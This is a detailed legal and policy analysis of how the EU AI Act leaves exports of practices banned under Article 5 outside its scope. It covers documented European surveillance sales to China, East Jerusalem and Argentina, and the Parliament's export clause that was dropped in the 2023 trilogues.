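# The EU AI Act and the export of AI systems banned inside the EU

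## What the AI Act bans, and why exports fall outside it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for companies that supply AI systems in the EU and for organisations that use them there, and it bans some practices, such as reading employees' emotions from their faces. The bans apply to the EU's own market, so a company in France or Germany may build a system for a banned purpose and sell it to a customer outside the EU without breaking the Act. Amnesty International, Access Now and other rights groups call this a loophole, though "export gap" is a more neutral term.

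The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe four tiers. The Act does not regulate minimal-risk systems. Some others, such as chatbots, come with a duty to inform the people who interact with them. High-risk systems, which include many recruitment and credit-scoring tools, are legal but must meet many requirements. Article 5 prohibits the top tier, "unacceptable risk".

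Article 5 originally contained eight prohibitions. They concern harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, untargeted scraping of face images to build databases, emotion recognition at work and in education, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation, and live face recognition by police in public places. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, an amendment of July 2026 added "nudifier" systems and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, effective 2 December 2026.

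The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, eighteen months ahead of most of the Act, according to the timetable in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace-safety standards. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of annual turnover, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch reported in *As of February 2025* (2025). About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement under Article 5. Interpretation has therefore relied on the Act's text and the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively.

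### How the gap arises

No article of the Act exempts exports by name. The gap results from how several provisions combine, starting with Article 2(1), which lists the people and organisations the Act covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the wording. Point (a) covers providers that market an AI system or put it into service in the Union, wherever they are based. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Point (b) covers deployers that are established or located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as a school or a police force.

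The Act covers a deployer based on where it is located, but a provider based on where it supplies its systems. A developer in France is therefore treated the same as one in Seoul, and each is covered when it supplies the Union market.

Two definitions determine what counts as supplying the Union market. Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available "on the Union market". Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as the first supply of a system "directly to the deployer or for own use in the Union". The second definition is slightly ambiguous because "in the Union" could modify only "own use", in which case a first delivery to a deployer anywhere in the world would qualify. Article 2(1)(a) largely rules out that reading, because it covers only providers who place systems on the market or put them into service in the Union.

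These definitions come from older EU product law, which deals with exports quite explicitly. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's manual on product rules (2022), a product is not placed on the market if it is made in a member state "with a view to exporting it to a third country", meaning one outside the EU. The same goes for components. If a French software house sells a module to a German company that builds it into a product for export, the sale does not count as making the module available on the Union market, even though it crosses a border inside the EU. The Blue Guide predates the AI Act and mainly covers physical goods, so it does not settle the matter. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines refer to it for the meaning of these terms, and their own examples all concern systems that enter the Union or stay in it.

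Under Article 3(3), a developer becomes a provider only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service. A firm that sells only to customers abroad does neither in the Act's terms, so it may not be a provider.

The system is still developed inside the EU, but Article 5 does not list development among the acts it forbids. Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until the system is placed on the EU market or put into service there. The European Commission explains this exclusion by the Act's "market-based logic". A system meant only for export never reaches that point, so the Act never begins to apply to it. Other EU law, especially data protection law, still governs the development work. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a firm could not rely on it to try out its export product on pupils in a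 French school.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a clause that would have covered exports, but the adopted Act does not contain it. The 2026 amendment did not change this, as the marked-up version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows no changes to paragraphs 1 or 8.

### One product, four customers

Suppose a firm in Lyon develops software that uses a classroom camera to report which pupils are bored, anxious or angry. The software has no medical or safety purpose, so the exceptions in Article 5(1)(f) do not apply. The firm finds four customers.

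**(a) A school in Spain.** The firm breaches Article 5 by placing the system on the Union market and putting it into service for this purpose. The school is a deployer in the Union and commits a separate breach by using the software.

**(b) The education ministry of a third country, for its own schools.** The text also settles this case, in the firm's favour, because the firm supplies nothing on the Union market, the ministry is a deployer outside the Union, and nobody uses the results inside it. This makes the sale a clear example of the export gap. No court has confirmed this reading, but the definitions and the Blue Guide support it, and it is hard to find a provision that contradicts it.

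**(c) A tutoring company in a third country runs the software on video of pupils in Spain and sends the reports to their schools.** Article 2(1)(c) applies here because it extends the Act to providers and deployers in third countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The reason is in *Recital 22*, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, on the European Commission's site. An organisation in the EU could otherwise hire a foreign contractor, send it data, and receive the output of a system that nobody had sold or used in the Union. The recital lists preventing such circumvention as an aim.

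The tutoring company fits that description closely, so the Act covers it. Its conduct is very probably a prohibited use, even though the European Commission describes "use" as something that happens after a system has reached the market or gone into service, and this system has done neither in the Union. Requiring either step to happen in the Union first would leave Article 2(1)(c) without effect for most of the bans, and commentators do not read the article that way. AlgorithmWatch takes the bans to protect people in the EU from systems operated elsewhere. So does Benedikt Bartylla, a doctoral researcher at the University of Marburg, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, which gives the example of a foreign dating app that uses prohibited biometric categorisation to match users in the EU.

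Article 2(1)(c) applies to providers and deployers located in a third country, so it does not cover the seller in Lyon. Article 2(1)(a) does not cover the firm either, because it sold the software abroad. Read literally, the Act would cover a Korean developer who sold the same software to the same tutoring company, but not the French firm. Whether a court would have to accept this result is arguable. It could appeal to the aim of preventing circumvention, although the recital also mentions only operators established in third countries.

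The meaning of "used in the Union" is also unclear in some cases. For example, the buyer might be a chain of schools abroad whose pupils all live abroad, while a parent company in Madrid reads a monthly summary of their moods. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, count the meaning of "used" among the questions that still need careful interpretation. Bartylla argues that the location of the affected people is usually the wrong test. Where another EU law already governs the activity and addresses similar risks, he would apply that law's territorial rules. For emotion data, this would normally be the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that it "is used" there. Bartylla reports that the Parliament had put intent into an operative provision and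 that the negotiators moved it to the recital. In his view, a deployer who knows that the output goes to the EU has sufficient intent.

**(d) The customer is again a foreign ministry, but the firm runs the software on its own servers in France.** The ministry uploads classroom video and gets scores back. The European Commission counts cloud access as a way of supplying a system, but the test is whether the firm offers the system in a member state, not where the servers are. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, an online offer counts if it targets users in the Union, judged by factors such as language, payment options and delivery area. If the Lyon firm also advertises the service to European schools, it has a problem whatever the ministry does. If it serves only the ministry under a private contract, it has probably placed nothing on the Union market.

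Identifying the deployer is harder. If it is the ministry, case (d) becomes the same as case (b). If it is the firm, then a deployer established in the Union is using an emotion recognition system in education, and Article 2(1)(b) applies regardless of where the output goes. The European Commission ties "authority" over a system to responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. It adds that an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control. A ministry that chooses the schools, sets the thresholds and logs in to a hosted tool looks like the deployer. A firm that takes in raw video, decides how to analyse it and sells finished reports looks more like a deployer itself.

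Even then, the firm could argue that the ban does not apply, because Article 1 describes the Act's purpose as protection against harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union" and these pupils are elsewhere. But the wording of Article 5(1)(f) does not limit the ban to schools in the EU. There is a similar dispute over whether the Act applies to developers who keep an AI system for internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats this as an open question and examines Article 2(1)(b) as one ground for applying the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it does apply, since they interpret "putting into service" to include in-house development and deployment. An exporter who wants to avoid the Act would be safer shipping the software than running it.

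### Banned practices and banned products

Article 5 bans practices more than technologies. Critics often speak of the export of "banned systems", which is fair shorthand, and AlgorithmWatch writes that systems which EU regulators consider incompatible with human rights "can still be exported to third countries". But the distinction between practices and technologies affects what the export gap contains. The original entries compare as follows.

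| Article 5(1) | Practice | Acts forbidden | Outside the ban, even in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Sale, putting into service, use | Cases where significant harm is neither caused nor likely |
| (b) | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation | Sale, putting into service, use | Same harm threshold as (a) |
| (c) | Social scoring | Sale, putting into service, use | Scores that lead to no unjustified treatment and no penalty in an unrelated context |
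| (d) | Predicting individual crime | Sale, putting into service, use | Predictions that do not rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| (e) | Scraping faces for recognition databases | Sale, putting into service, use | Targeted collection |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Sale, putting into service, use | Medical and safety purposes; all other settings |
| (g) | Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Sale, putting into service, use | Labelling of lawfully acquired datasets; some police categorisation |
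| (h) | Live face recognition and similar identification by police in public | Use only | Sale; use for three listed objectives |

The Act bars a Spanish school from buying emotion recognition software that a Spanish shop could buy to read its customers' faces, subject to the Act's other rules. If the shop's manager then used the software on staff, that use would be unlawful. The European Commission gives a very similar example, in which an employer breaks the ban by inferring workers' emotions even if the supplier's contract ruled out that use. The Act forbids the combination of a tool with a setting and a purpose, and a developer can often change the setting and purpose without changing the code.

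The ban on face scraping, by contrast, does apply to some exporters. A company in the EU that sells a scraping tool abroad falls under case (b). But a company that runs the scraper itself in the EU and sells the resulting database abroad is using a prohibited system in the EU, and the customer's location should make no difference.

The phrase "banned in the EU" is most misleading for live face recognition. The formal term is real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Article 5(1)(h) restricts only its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The European Commission confirms that this entry in the list of banned practices, unlike the others, applies to use alone. Police may still use the technology to search for certain victims and missing persons, to prevent a specific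 and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow this, and a judge or independent authority must normally authorise each use in advance. AlgorithmWatch points out that recognition from recorded footage is not on the list.

A French company may therefore sell live face recognition to the Spanish police. If it exports the same product to police in a third country, it is selling something it could lawfully sell at home, but to a buyer under different legal limits. For the other seven entries in Article 5, the Act forbids sale for the listed purpose inside the Union but not abroad. A rule against exporting whatever Article 5 keeps off the Union market would close that gap, but it would not stop exports of live face recognition to police.

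## European surveillance exports and the case made by rights groups, 2020 to 2023

The critics rely on a fairly small number of sales by companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, all made years before the AI Act existed. Their main source is Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020), a report on EU exports of surveillance technology to China. Later research on East Jerusalem and Latin America added a few more cases.

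### Sales to Chinese police and universities

Amnesty International did the research between October 2019 and September 2020. It shortlisted European companies from press coverage, company websites and industry reports, then searched databases of Chinese public tenders for those companies and their products. It also sent its findings to the companies, all of which supplied details of the transactions. The individual sales are therefore well documented, but the report cannot show how common such sales were, because Amnesty chose China in advance, concentrated on government buyers and did not follow every lead.

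In the French case, a subsidiary of the company Morpho won a 2015 tender to supply face recognition equipment to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, the city's police. Morpho merged with another firm in 2017 and became IDEMIA, which confirmed the sale. IDEMIA said the system searches recorded footage to help detectives after a crime and does not work on live video. It also said that since the merger it has had a policy of not selling identification systems to Chinese authorities, partly because of how they might use them. Amnesty International welcomed the policy, but IDEMIA gave the group no evidence that anyone had assessed the human rights risks of the 2015 sale.

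Axis Communications, a Swedish maker of network cameras, had more extensive dealings with the Chinese police. It supplied cameras in the southern city of Guilin for Skynet, a national video surveillance programme. In a customer story on its website, Axis wrote that the city planned to go from 8,000 cameras to 30,000 within a year. Tenders from 2015 and 2018 list Axis equipment for Skynet projects in Lingchuan County, which Guilin administers, though Axis confirmed only a 2015 project in a different county. In 2018 a reseller won a contract to supply Axis cameras to a branch of the Shanghai police for another national programme, Sharp Eyes. Police in the city of Jingjiang bought Axis cameras for a system that combined video with data from criminal investigations, traffic management and patrols.

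Axis replied that it had no information at the time suggesting a use that could violate human rights. This is hard to reconcile with the customer stories, as Amnesty International pointed out to the company. Axis also said that it screens the buyers it knows about, but sales through resellers can hide the final customer. According to a press release from Amnesty International (2020), the company added that it needed no licence to export the cameras. That was correct, and the report's main complaint was that no licence was required.

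The Dutch company, Noldus Information Technology, makes research software. Its FaceReader program classifies facial expressions such as anger, happiness and disgust, while The Observer XT helps researchers record and analyse behaviour. Amnesty International describes five sales:

- China's Ministry of Public Security bought FaceReader, as the Dutch outlet De Correspondent had reported in 2019. Noldus said the ministry used it for research on deception by senior figures suspected of corruption.
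- The ministry's university bought both products in 2017, to train investigators.
- The Fujian Police Academy bought The Observer XT in 2018, to improve the training of future prison managers.
- Shihezi University in Xinjiang, the region where the authorities have subjected Uyghurs to mass surveillance and detention, bought The Observer XT in 2012 for educational psychology.
- Xinjiang Normal University bought both products in late 2018, also for educational psychology.

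Noldus disputed the report more firmly than the other two companies. Its chief executive said the software "cannot be used for mass surveillance", according to DutchNews' *Dutch firm sold facial expressions technology to China* (2020). In a press statement, Noldus Information Technology (2020) complained that Amnesty's staff had repeatedly turned down demonstrations and trial licences. The director also told Voxweb that the company's contracts forbid misuse (*Radboud professors supplied surveillance software to China*).

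Amnesty International agrees with Noldus that the products are unsuitable for mass surveillance, and describes them as laboratory tools. It objects to who bought the software and what they could learn from it. At the time of the sales, FaceReader could also recognise faces and classify people by ethnicity, functions that Noldus removed in July 2019. Several customers belonged to a police and prison system that China uses against dissent. But Amnesty's report contains no evidence that anyone used the software against Uyghurs, and Amnesty did not investigate whether the university projects had direct links to state surveillance in Xinjiang.

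### Dutch cameras in East Jerusalem

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) examines Israeli forces' use of face recognition on Palestinians in Hebron and East Jerusalem. To identify suppliers, researchers photographed cameras in Jerusalem's Old City in 2021 and 2022 and compared them with pictures in manufacturers' catalogues. Near Damascus Gate, they found a camera branded TKH Security, a Dutch company, on a structure that the Israeli police operate. The TKH cameras they saw matched two models, one suited to reading licence plates and one that records in high resolution. They also found cameras under the Grundig brand, whose security business belongs to the same Dutch group.

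The police run a camera network in the Old City called Mabat 2000, which includes face recognition. Any camera sharp enough to capture faces could extend the network's reach. Amnesty International sees a high risk that TKH's cameras feed into it but has not established that they do, and says it cannot be certain which companies supply the face recognition. Cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision were far more common than TKH's. Amnesty's researchers saw dozens of them in the Old City, and partners at Tampere University counted at least 37 in the nearby district of Silwan.

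TKH Security's chief executive replied twice. He wrote that the company worked with more than 500 distributors and had done no business with its Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, since August 2019. He also wrote that the company had no access to the cameras or their data, and no direct business relationship with the Israeli security forces. He did not address indirect sales or explain what checks the company makes on human rights risks. Amnesty International reported that in 2024 a Dutch investor, ASN Impact Investors, gave TKH Group a year to adopt such checks or lose its investment.

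### French face recognition in Argentina

*Tecnologia de vigilância na América Latina* (Pisanu, Arroyo et al., 2021), written for Access Now and three Latin American organisations, traces the suppliers of surveillance technology in Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador. It draws on procurement records, freedom of information requests and interviews. According to Access Now's English summary, *Surveillance Tech in Latin America*, most of the biometric technology came from Asia, the United States, Britain and France. Of the nine suppliers the full report examines most closely, only IDEMIA has its headquarters in the EU.

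IDEMIA made most of its sales in Argentina under its former name, Morpho. The city of Buenos Aires bought the company's Face Investigate software through a reseller in 2011, for more than $6 million, and began testing it in the metro to find pickpockets. The security ministry spent over $7 million on Morpho's biometric technology in 2014 and 2015. The federal police used another product, Face Detective, to identify people in crowds, and demonstrated it in a Buenos Aires railway station in January 2019. Pisanu and colleagues found no recent dealings between the three governments and the company under its new name.

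IDEMIA replied that it has no surveillance technology in the three countries, only biometric identification for forensic work. Access Now's *Remote biometric surveillance in Latin America* (2023) rejects this answer, arguing that any technology for recognising people remotely is surveillance technology. The disagreement is partly about the definition of surveillance technology. The company's description fits software that compares a suspect's picture with stored images reasonably well, but not software that picks people out of a crowd.

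### Would Article 5 have covered these sales?

The companies made these sales before the Act existed. Article 5, as adopted, would not forbid most of the same sales to similar customers inside the EU.

| Product and customer | AI system? | Would Article 5 forbid the sale in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Morpho face recognition, Shanghai police | Yes | No; it does not list recognition from recorded footage |
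| Axis cameras, Chinese police | Not by themselves | No |
| FaceReader, Chinese ministry and universities | Yes | Possibly, depending on setting and purpose |
| The Observer XT, Chinese universities and police academy | Probably not | No |
| TKH cameras, East Jerusalem | Not by themselves | No |
| Morpho face recognition, Argentine police | Yes | No; it restricts live use by police, not sale |

To count as an AI system under the Act, a system must infer outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from the data it receives. An ordinary camera only records and transmits video, so it does not qualify. The software that recognises faces in the video does, but neither Amnesty report shows that Axis or TKH supplied that software.

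FaceReader comes closest to a prohibited product. Its use on corruption suspects would probably fall outside the ban on emotion recognition, but the sale to Xinjiang Normal University is more likely to fall within it because the customer is an educational institution. However, the Act excludes systems that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research, and Noldus sells FaceReader as a research tool.

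The older versions of FaceReader might also fall under the ban on inferring race from biometric data, because they classified people by ethnicity. Noldus says this served only to refine the emotion readings. If so, the feature could fall outside the ban, because the Act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes functions that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. But ethnicity recognition was probably not strictly necessary, since Noldus later removed it and kept selling the product.

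An export ban covering only the practices prohibited by Article 5 would therefore have stopped few of these sales, perhaps none. The evidence supports a broader rule on surveillance exports better than it supports the specific complaint that the EU exports AI it bans at home.

### The argument for an export ban

In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, the organisation's adviser on AI, Mher Hakobyan, used European surveillance sales to argue for an export ban in the Act. He accused EU lawmakers of "a flagrant double-standard" because they promoted the EU as a leader in ethical AI but seemed ready to let companies export technologies too harmful for use at home. The undated statement mentions the Dutch cameras in Jerusalem, which Amnesty made public in May 2023, and describes the Act as still under negotiation, so it dates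 from between May and the political agreement of December 2023.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU has judged certain uses of AI incompatible with fundamental rights.
2. People outside the EU have the same rights.
3. European companies supply the technology for these uses abroad.
4. The EU should therefore forbid them to supply it.

Hakobyan's statement calls for general bans on face recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing, but Article 5 bans only some forms of each. The charge of a double standard does not apply to products that companies may also sell inside the EU, such as face recognition for recorded footage. It is much stronger for social scoring or emotion recognition in schools.

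Hakobyan also overstates what the sales show, citing Amnesty International for the claim that the French, Swedish and Dutch systems "have been used in China's mass surveillance programs targeting Uyghurs". The 2020 report places Axis cameras in mass surveillance programmes in Guilin, Shanghai and Jingjiang, but the only products it traces to Xinjiang are the Noldus programs, which it describes as unsuitable for mass surveillance.

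It is not clear that the EU has a duty to protect a pupil abroad from a product that a French company sells to a foreign government, though few people would deny that the pupil has the same right to privacy as a pupil in Spain. Amnesty International bases the right to privacy on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which obliges a state to protect people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Someone whom a foreign police force watches with French software is normally neither in France nor under its control.

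Amnesty and Access Now judge the companies by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which businesses should identify and prevent harm linked to their products, wherever they operate. But according to the official commentary on the principles, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor prohibits them from doing so. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in 2018, when it said that states must address corporate activities that foreseeably threaten lives in other countries. That comment concerns the right to life, however, and applying its reasoning to privacy would extend it considerably.

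Amnesty International also cites the Treaty on European Union, which commits the Union to upholding human rights in its relations with the wider world. An export ban would be a natural way to meet that commitment, but the treaty leaves the choice of means to the EU institutions and is hard to read as requiring a ban on any particular product.

Even without a legal duty to act, legislators who believe that a practice violates people's rights have a moral reason to stop their own companies from profiting from it. The EU can forbid a company in Lyon to sell a product without policing anyone abroad.

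If the EU banned these exports, foreign customers could still buy from suppliers outside the EU. Hikvision's presence in Jerusalem and the mostly non-European suppliers in Latin America suggest that many would. Some member states argued in 2018 that stricter controls in the EU alone would push development elsewhere. This gives good reason to doubt that a ban would protect many people, though the complaint about what the EU permits its own companies to do would remain.

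Amnesty International describes ten transactions with China, involving three companies, and says it has "only scratched the surface". It also cites market research that ranks Europe as the second-largest supplier of biometric technology to governments, in a world market forecast to reach €54 billion by 2025. The trade may be much larger than the ten transactions, but these figures do not show that, because they include fingerprint and iris systems, many of which have nothing to do with Article 5.

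The organisation also cites a 2016 count by Privacy International, in which Britain, France and Germany had about 35% of the world's 528 surveillance companies. More than half of the three countries' companies were British, and Britain has since left the EU. France and Germany together had 86, or about 16% of the total. The number of companies is also weak evidence of what they export.

Better figures would have been difficult to obtain because most of the products needed no export licence, so there were no licensing records to count. When rights groups criticised the adopted Act in 2024, in EDRi's *A dangerous precedent*, they still cited China and the occupied Palestinian territories as their examples and linked to Amnesty's announcements of the 2020 and 2023 findings.

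## The Parliament's export clause and its removal, June 2023 to July 2024

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act did not cover exports. Neither did the position that the member states' governments adopted unanimously in the Council on 6 December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a paper for negotiators, shows the two versions of Article 2(1) side by side. Both versions already had essentially the same three points on providers, users and foreign output as the adopted Act. The Council added importers, distributors, product manufacturers and providers' representatives in the EU. It also wanted to exempt "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", without conditions, which would have put building a product for export even further outside the Act.

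The Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary on its website. Members voted on the whole package, so the figures do not measure support for the export clause. The summary covers the new bans, the planned AI Office and the right to complain, but does not mention exports.

### What the Parliament adopted

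Amendment 147 added the clause as point (ca) of Article 2(1). Its official text (European Parliament, 2024) extends the Act to providers who place on the market or put into service "AI systems referred to in Article 5 outside the Union", if the provider or distributor is in the Union. The published amendments do not name the members who proposed the clause.

The justification for prohibiting export, in recital 10 as worded in Amendment 29, was that systems meant for unacceptable practices "should equally be deemed to be unacceptable outside the Union" because of the harm they do to fundamental rights. Amnesty International's charge of a double standard rests on essentially the same argument.

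The recital is clearer than the clause. The Parliament did not change the definition of "placing on the market", which refers only to the *Union* market, so no one can place a system on the market outside the Union. Nor did it adapt the term in Article 5. A court would probably have applied the clause despite this contradiction, because the clause would otherwise have had almost no effect and the recital states its aim plainly. But an exporter facing a fine would have had a decent argument against applying it.

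The clause also differed from the recital in whom it covered. The recital mentions only providers residing in the Union, whereas the clause would also have applied to a Korean developer who sold to a third country through a distributor in Rotterdam. But a French group might have escaped the clause by letting a foreign subsidiary develop the system and sell it under the subsidiary's own name.

### What the clause would have caught

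The clause's effect depended on Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices. The Parliament's version of that list was much longer than the final one. The entries most relevant to surveillance exports compare as follows.

| Practice | Parliament's Article 5, June 2023 | Adopted Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | No sale, putting into service or use in policing, border control, work or education | Same acts, but only in work and education |
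| Predicting crime | No sale, putting into service or use, for individuals or groups, including predictions from location or past offences | Same acts, but only for individuals and only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | No sale, putting into service or use for sensitive or protected characteristics | Same acts, but for a shorter list of traits and with room for some police uses |
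| Scraping faces for recognition databases | No sale, putting into service or use | Same |
| Face recognition from recorded footage | No putting into service or use without judicial authorisation in a serious criminal case | Not on the list |
| Live face recognition in public places | No use by anyone | No use by police, with three exceptions |

With this longer list, the clause would have covered several of the sales that Amnesty International documented in China, had it existed at the time. Morpho's system for the Shanghai police searched recorded footage. Supplying it directly to the police would have counted as putting it into service, and a foreign police force could hardly have shown judicial authorisation "in accordance with Union law", as the Parliament's text required. China's Ministry of Public Security used FaceReader on corruption suspects, which probably falls within "the areas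 of law enforcement".

Under the Parliament's text, the company behind FaceReader would also have found it harder to rely on an exemption for research tools. A recital called for excluding systems developed solely for research, but the corresponding article exempted only research and testing before a system reaches the market. The explicit exemption for finished research systems came from the Council.

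Other sales would still have been legal. No version of Article 5 would have covered the cameras in Guilin and East Jerusalem. For recorded footage, the Parliament had banned putting systems into service and using them, but not placing them on the market. The definition of putting into service requires supply "directly to the deployer", so, read literally, the ban could easily have been avoided by selling through a reseller, which is how the city of Buenos Aires bought its Morpho software.

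The clause is hardest to interpret for live face recognition systems. It covered systems "referred to in Article 5", which include them, but the Parliament, like the Commission before it, had banned only their use. The clause would therefore have brought the exporter within the Act without giving the exporter anything to breach. The recital suggests a wider reading, in which exporting the systems was itself forbidden. Oddly, a company could then have sold them to a city in Spain, which could not lawfully have used them in the street, but not to a city in Argentina.

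The Parliament's export clause would have been a fairly strong response to the sales that rights groups complained about if it had been combined with the Parliament's longer list of banned practices, but a weak one with the final list.

### Row 113b

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened their first trilogue on 14 June 2023, immediately after the vote. They worked from a table with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for a draft agreement. The export clause was in row 113b. Each row was coloured green if the negotiators had provisionally agreed, yellow if the Parliament still had to make final checks, and red if the negotiators had left the point for later.

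The first sign of trouble for the clause is in the Council of the European Union's document 13157/23, a note of 25 September from the Council's presidency to the member states' ambassadors. On page 255, the fourth column has no draft text for the clause, only an unattributed remark in square brackets that it is "a point to be carefully discussed" and that it resembles exports, which are "not under the same legal basis as this regulation". The clause's row, 113b, was the only red row in Article 2(1).

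In the same note, the ambassadors were asked for flexibility on only three points of the Act's scope: references to democracy and the rule of law, the national security exemption, and an exemption for open-source components. The note included no request about exports. The third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, ended without agreement on scope.

The Council of the European Union's note of 17 October 2023, document 13921/23, has the same title and does not mention the clause. The clause would naturally have appeared in the second annex, which sets out possible compromises on the prohibitions. The annex suggests, for example, limiting the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and schools and treating police and border uses as high-risk. It discusses nearly every prohibition the Parliament had added or widened, but not whether any of them should apply to sales abroad.

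The clause next appears in document 15688/23, the Council of the European Union's note of 24 November 2023, under the same title. By then the table had a fifth column for the presidency's proposals, and on page 16 the entry for row 113b reads "deleted", without a reason. The row was still red, so this was a proposal to the Parliament and not yet agreed text. All the other rows in Article 2(1) had turned green.

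Before the December trilogue, the presidency asked the ambassadors to confirm the green rows in the first part of the Act and to answer six questions on subjects such as the prohibitions, police exceptions and national security. Row 113b was not green, and none of the questions concerned it. The ambassadors had the annex and could have raised the point themselves, but neither the September note nor the November one listed it for decision. This suggests that few negotiators saw the clause as a major issue.

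The fifth trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and produced a political agreement two days later. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. None of the seven points in Article 2(1) of the published law covers sales outside the Union, and the recital also lost its two sentences on exports. The Parliament had more success with another request on Article 2, for conditions on the exemption for foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police and courts. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, paragraph 4 limits the exemption to countries and organisations that provide "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights.

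### Was the legal objection sound?

The EU can adopt a law only if its treaties give it the power, and the law must name the treaty article that serves as its legal basis. The AI Act names two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as the copy in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* shows. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly, and Article 16 covers the protection of personal data. Trade with third countries, including export policy, comes under a different article, 207.

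The unsigned remark was therefore right that export rules normally have a different legal basis. The committee report that preceded the June vote (European Parliament, 2023) cites Articles 16 and 114. The June amendments gave Article 16 a larger role, but the Parliament proposed the export ban without adding Article 207, which covers the EU's power over trade.

The Parliament could have argued that the export clause did not need a separate legal basis. The Court of Justice chooses a law's legal basis according to its main aim and content, and an incidental aim does not need its own. In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01), decided in 2002, the Court considered a directive that capped the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide yields of cigarettes, including those made in the EU for export. It held that the internal market article, now Article 114, was enough even for the exported cigarettes,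 because smugglers might bring them back into the EU and undermine the limits there.

That reasoning does not transfer easily to the AI Act. Software can return to the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) already covers foreign operators whose output is used in the Union. But Recital 10 justified the Parliament's clause by the harm to people's rights outside the Union, and the Parliament did not defend it as a way of protecting the internal market. A company challenging the clause would have quoted that recital, and might have won if the Act had rested on Articles 114 and 16 alone.

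Adding Article 207 would have been the obvious remedy. The Court allows a law to have several legal bases when it pursues several linked aims and none of them is incidental. It has refused to combine articles whose legislative procedures conflict, but Articles 16, 114 and 207 all use the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Parliament and the Council decide together and the Council normally votes by qualified majority. Adding the article unnecessarily would also have carried little risk. The tobacco directive had cited the trade article as well, and the Court called this a mistake but upheld the directive because the extra citation had not made the procedure irregular.

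### Two laws that ban exports

The Forced Labour Regulation (2024/3015), the closest precedent, shows that one EU law can both regulate the internal market and ban exports. It forbids companies to sell products made with forced labour on the EU market or to export them. Its legal bases are Articles 114 and 207. The Commission had proposed this combination in September 2022, more than a year before the deal on the AI Act, so the negotiators already had a model to follow.

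The Anti-Torture Regulation (2019/125) has Article 207 as its only legal basis. It bans the export of goods that have no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows, electric chairs and spiked batons, and it requires licences for some other goods that police or prison staff could misuse. The EU has had rules of this kind since 2005. They protect people in other countries from products that European companies might sell to those countries' governments, and the Parliament wanted its clause to do the same. This is strong evidence that the EU can use its trade powers to protect human rights abroad.

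Neither law shows that the Parliament's clause would have worked as written. A customs officer can check a spiked baton against a list, but the legal status of emotion recognition software depends on the setting in which it is used. An export ban based on Article 5 would therefore require authorities to establish what a foreign buyer intends to do with a system. The Forced Labour Regulation avoids this difficulty because it applies to products based on how they were made, which does not change with the customer. Software can also leave the EU as a download that no customs officer sees.

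### What a workable clause would have needed

Naming Article 207 in the preamble would have taken one line, but the other changes would have taken more work. The negotiators would have needed to define export so that it covered downloads and probably remote access, remove the conflict with the definition of placing on the market, and decide how much an exporter must find out about a customer's plans.

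Under the European Parliament's version, national supervisory authorities would have enforced the export ban with the powers of market surveillance authorities, which check products on the Union market. These authorities do not license exports or investigate buyers abroad. The Anti-Torture Regulation, by comparison, relies on customs and national licensing authorities.

Under Article 293 of the treaty, the Council can generally amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes only by unanimity, so a single government could have blocked an export ban at this stage if the Commission had opposed it. Whether the Commission would have done so is unknown. The governments were also reluctant to accept more prohibitions even inside the EU, and the Council's November note refers to their "very limited flexibilities".

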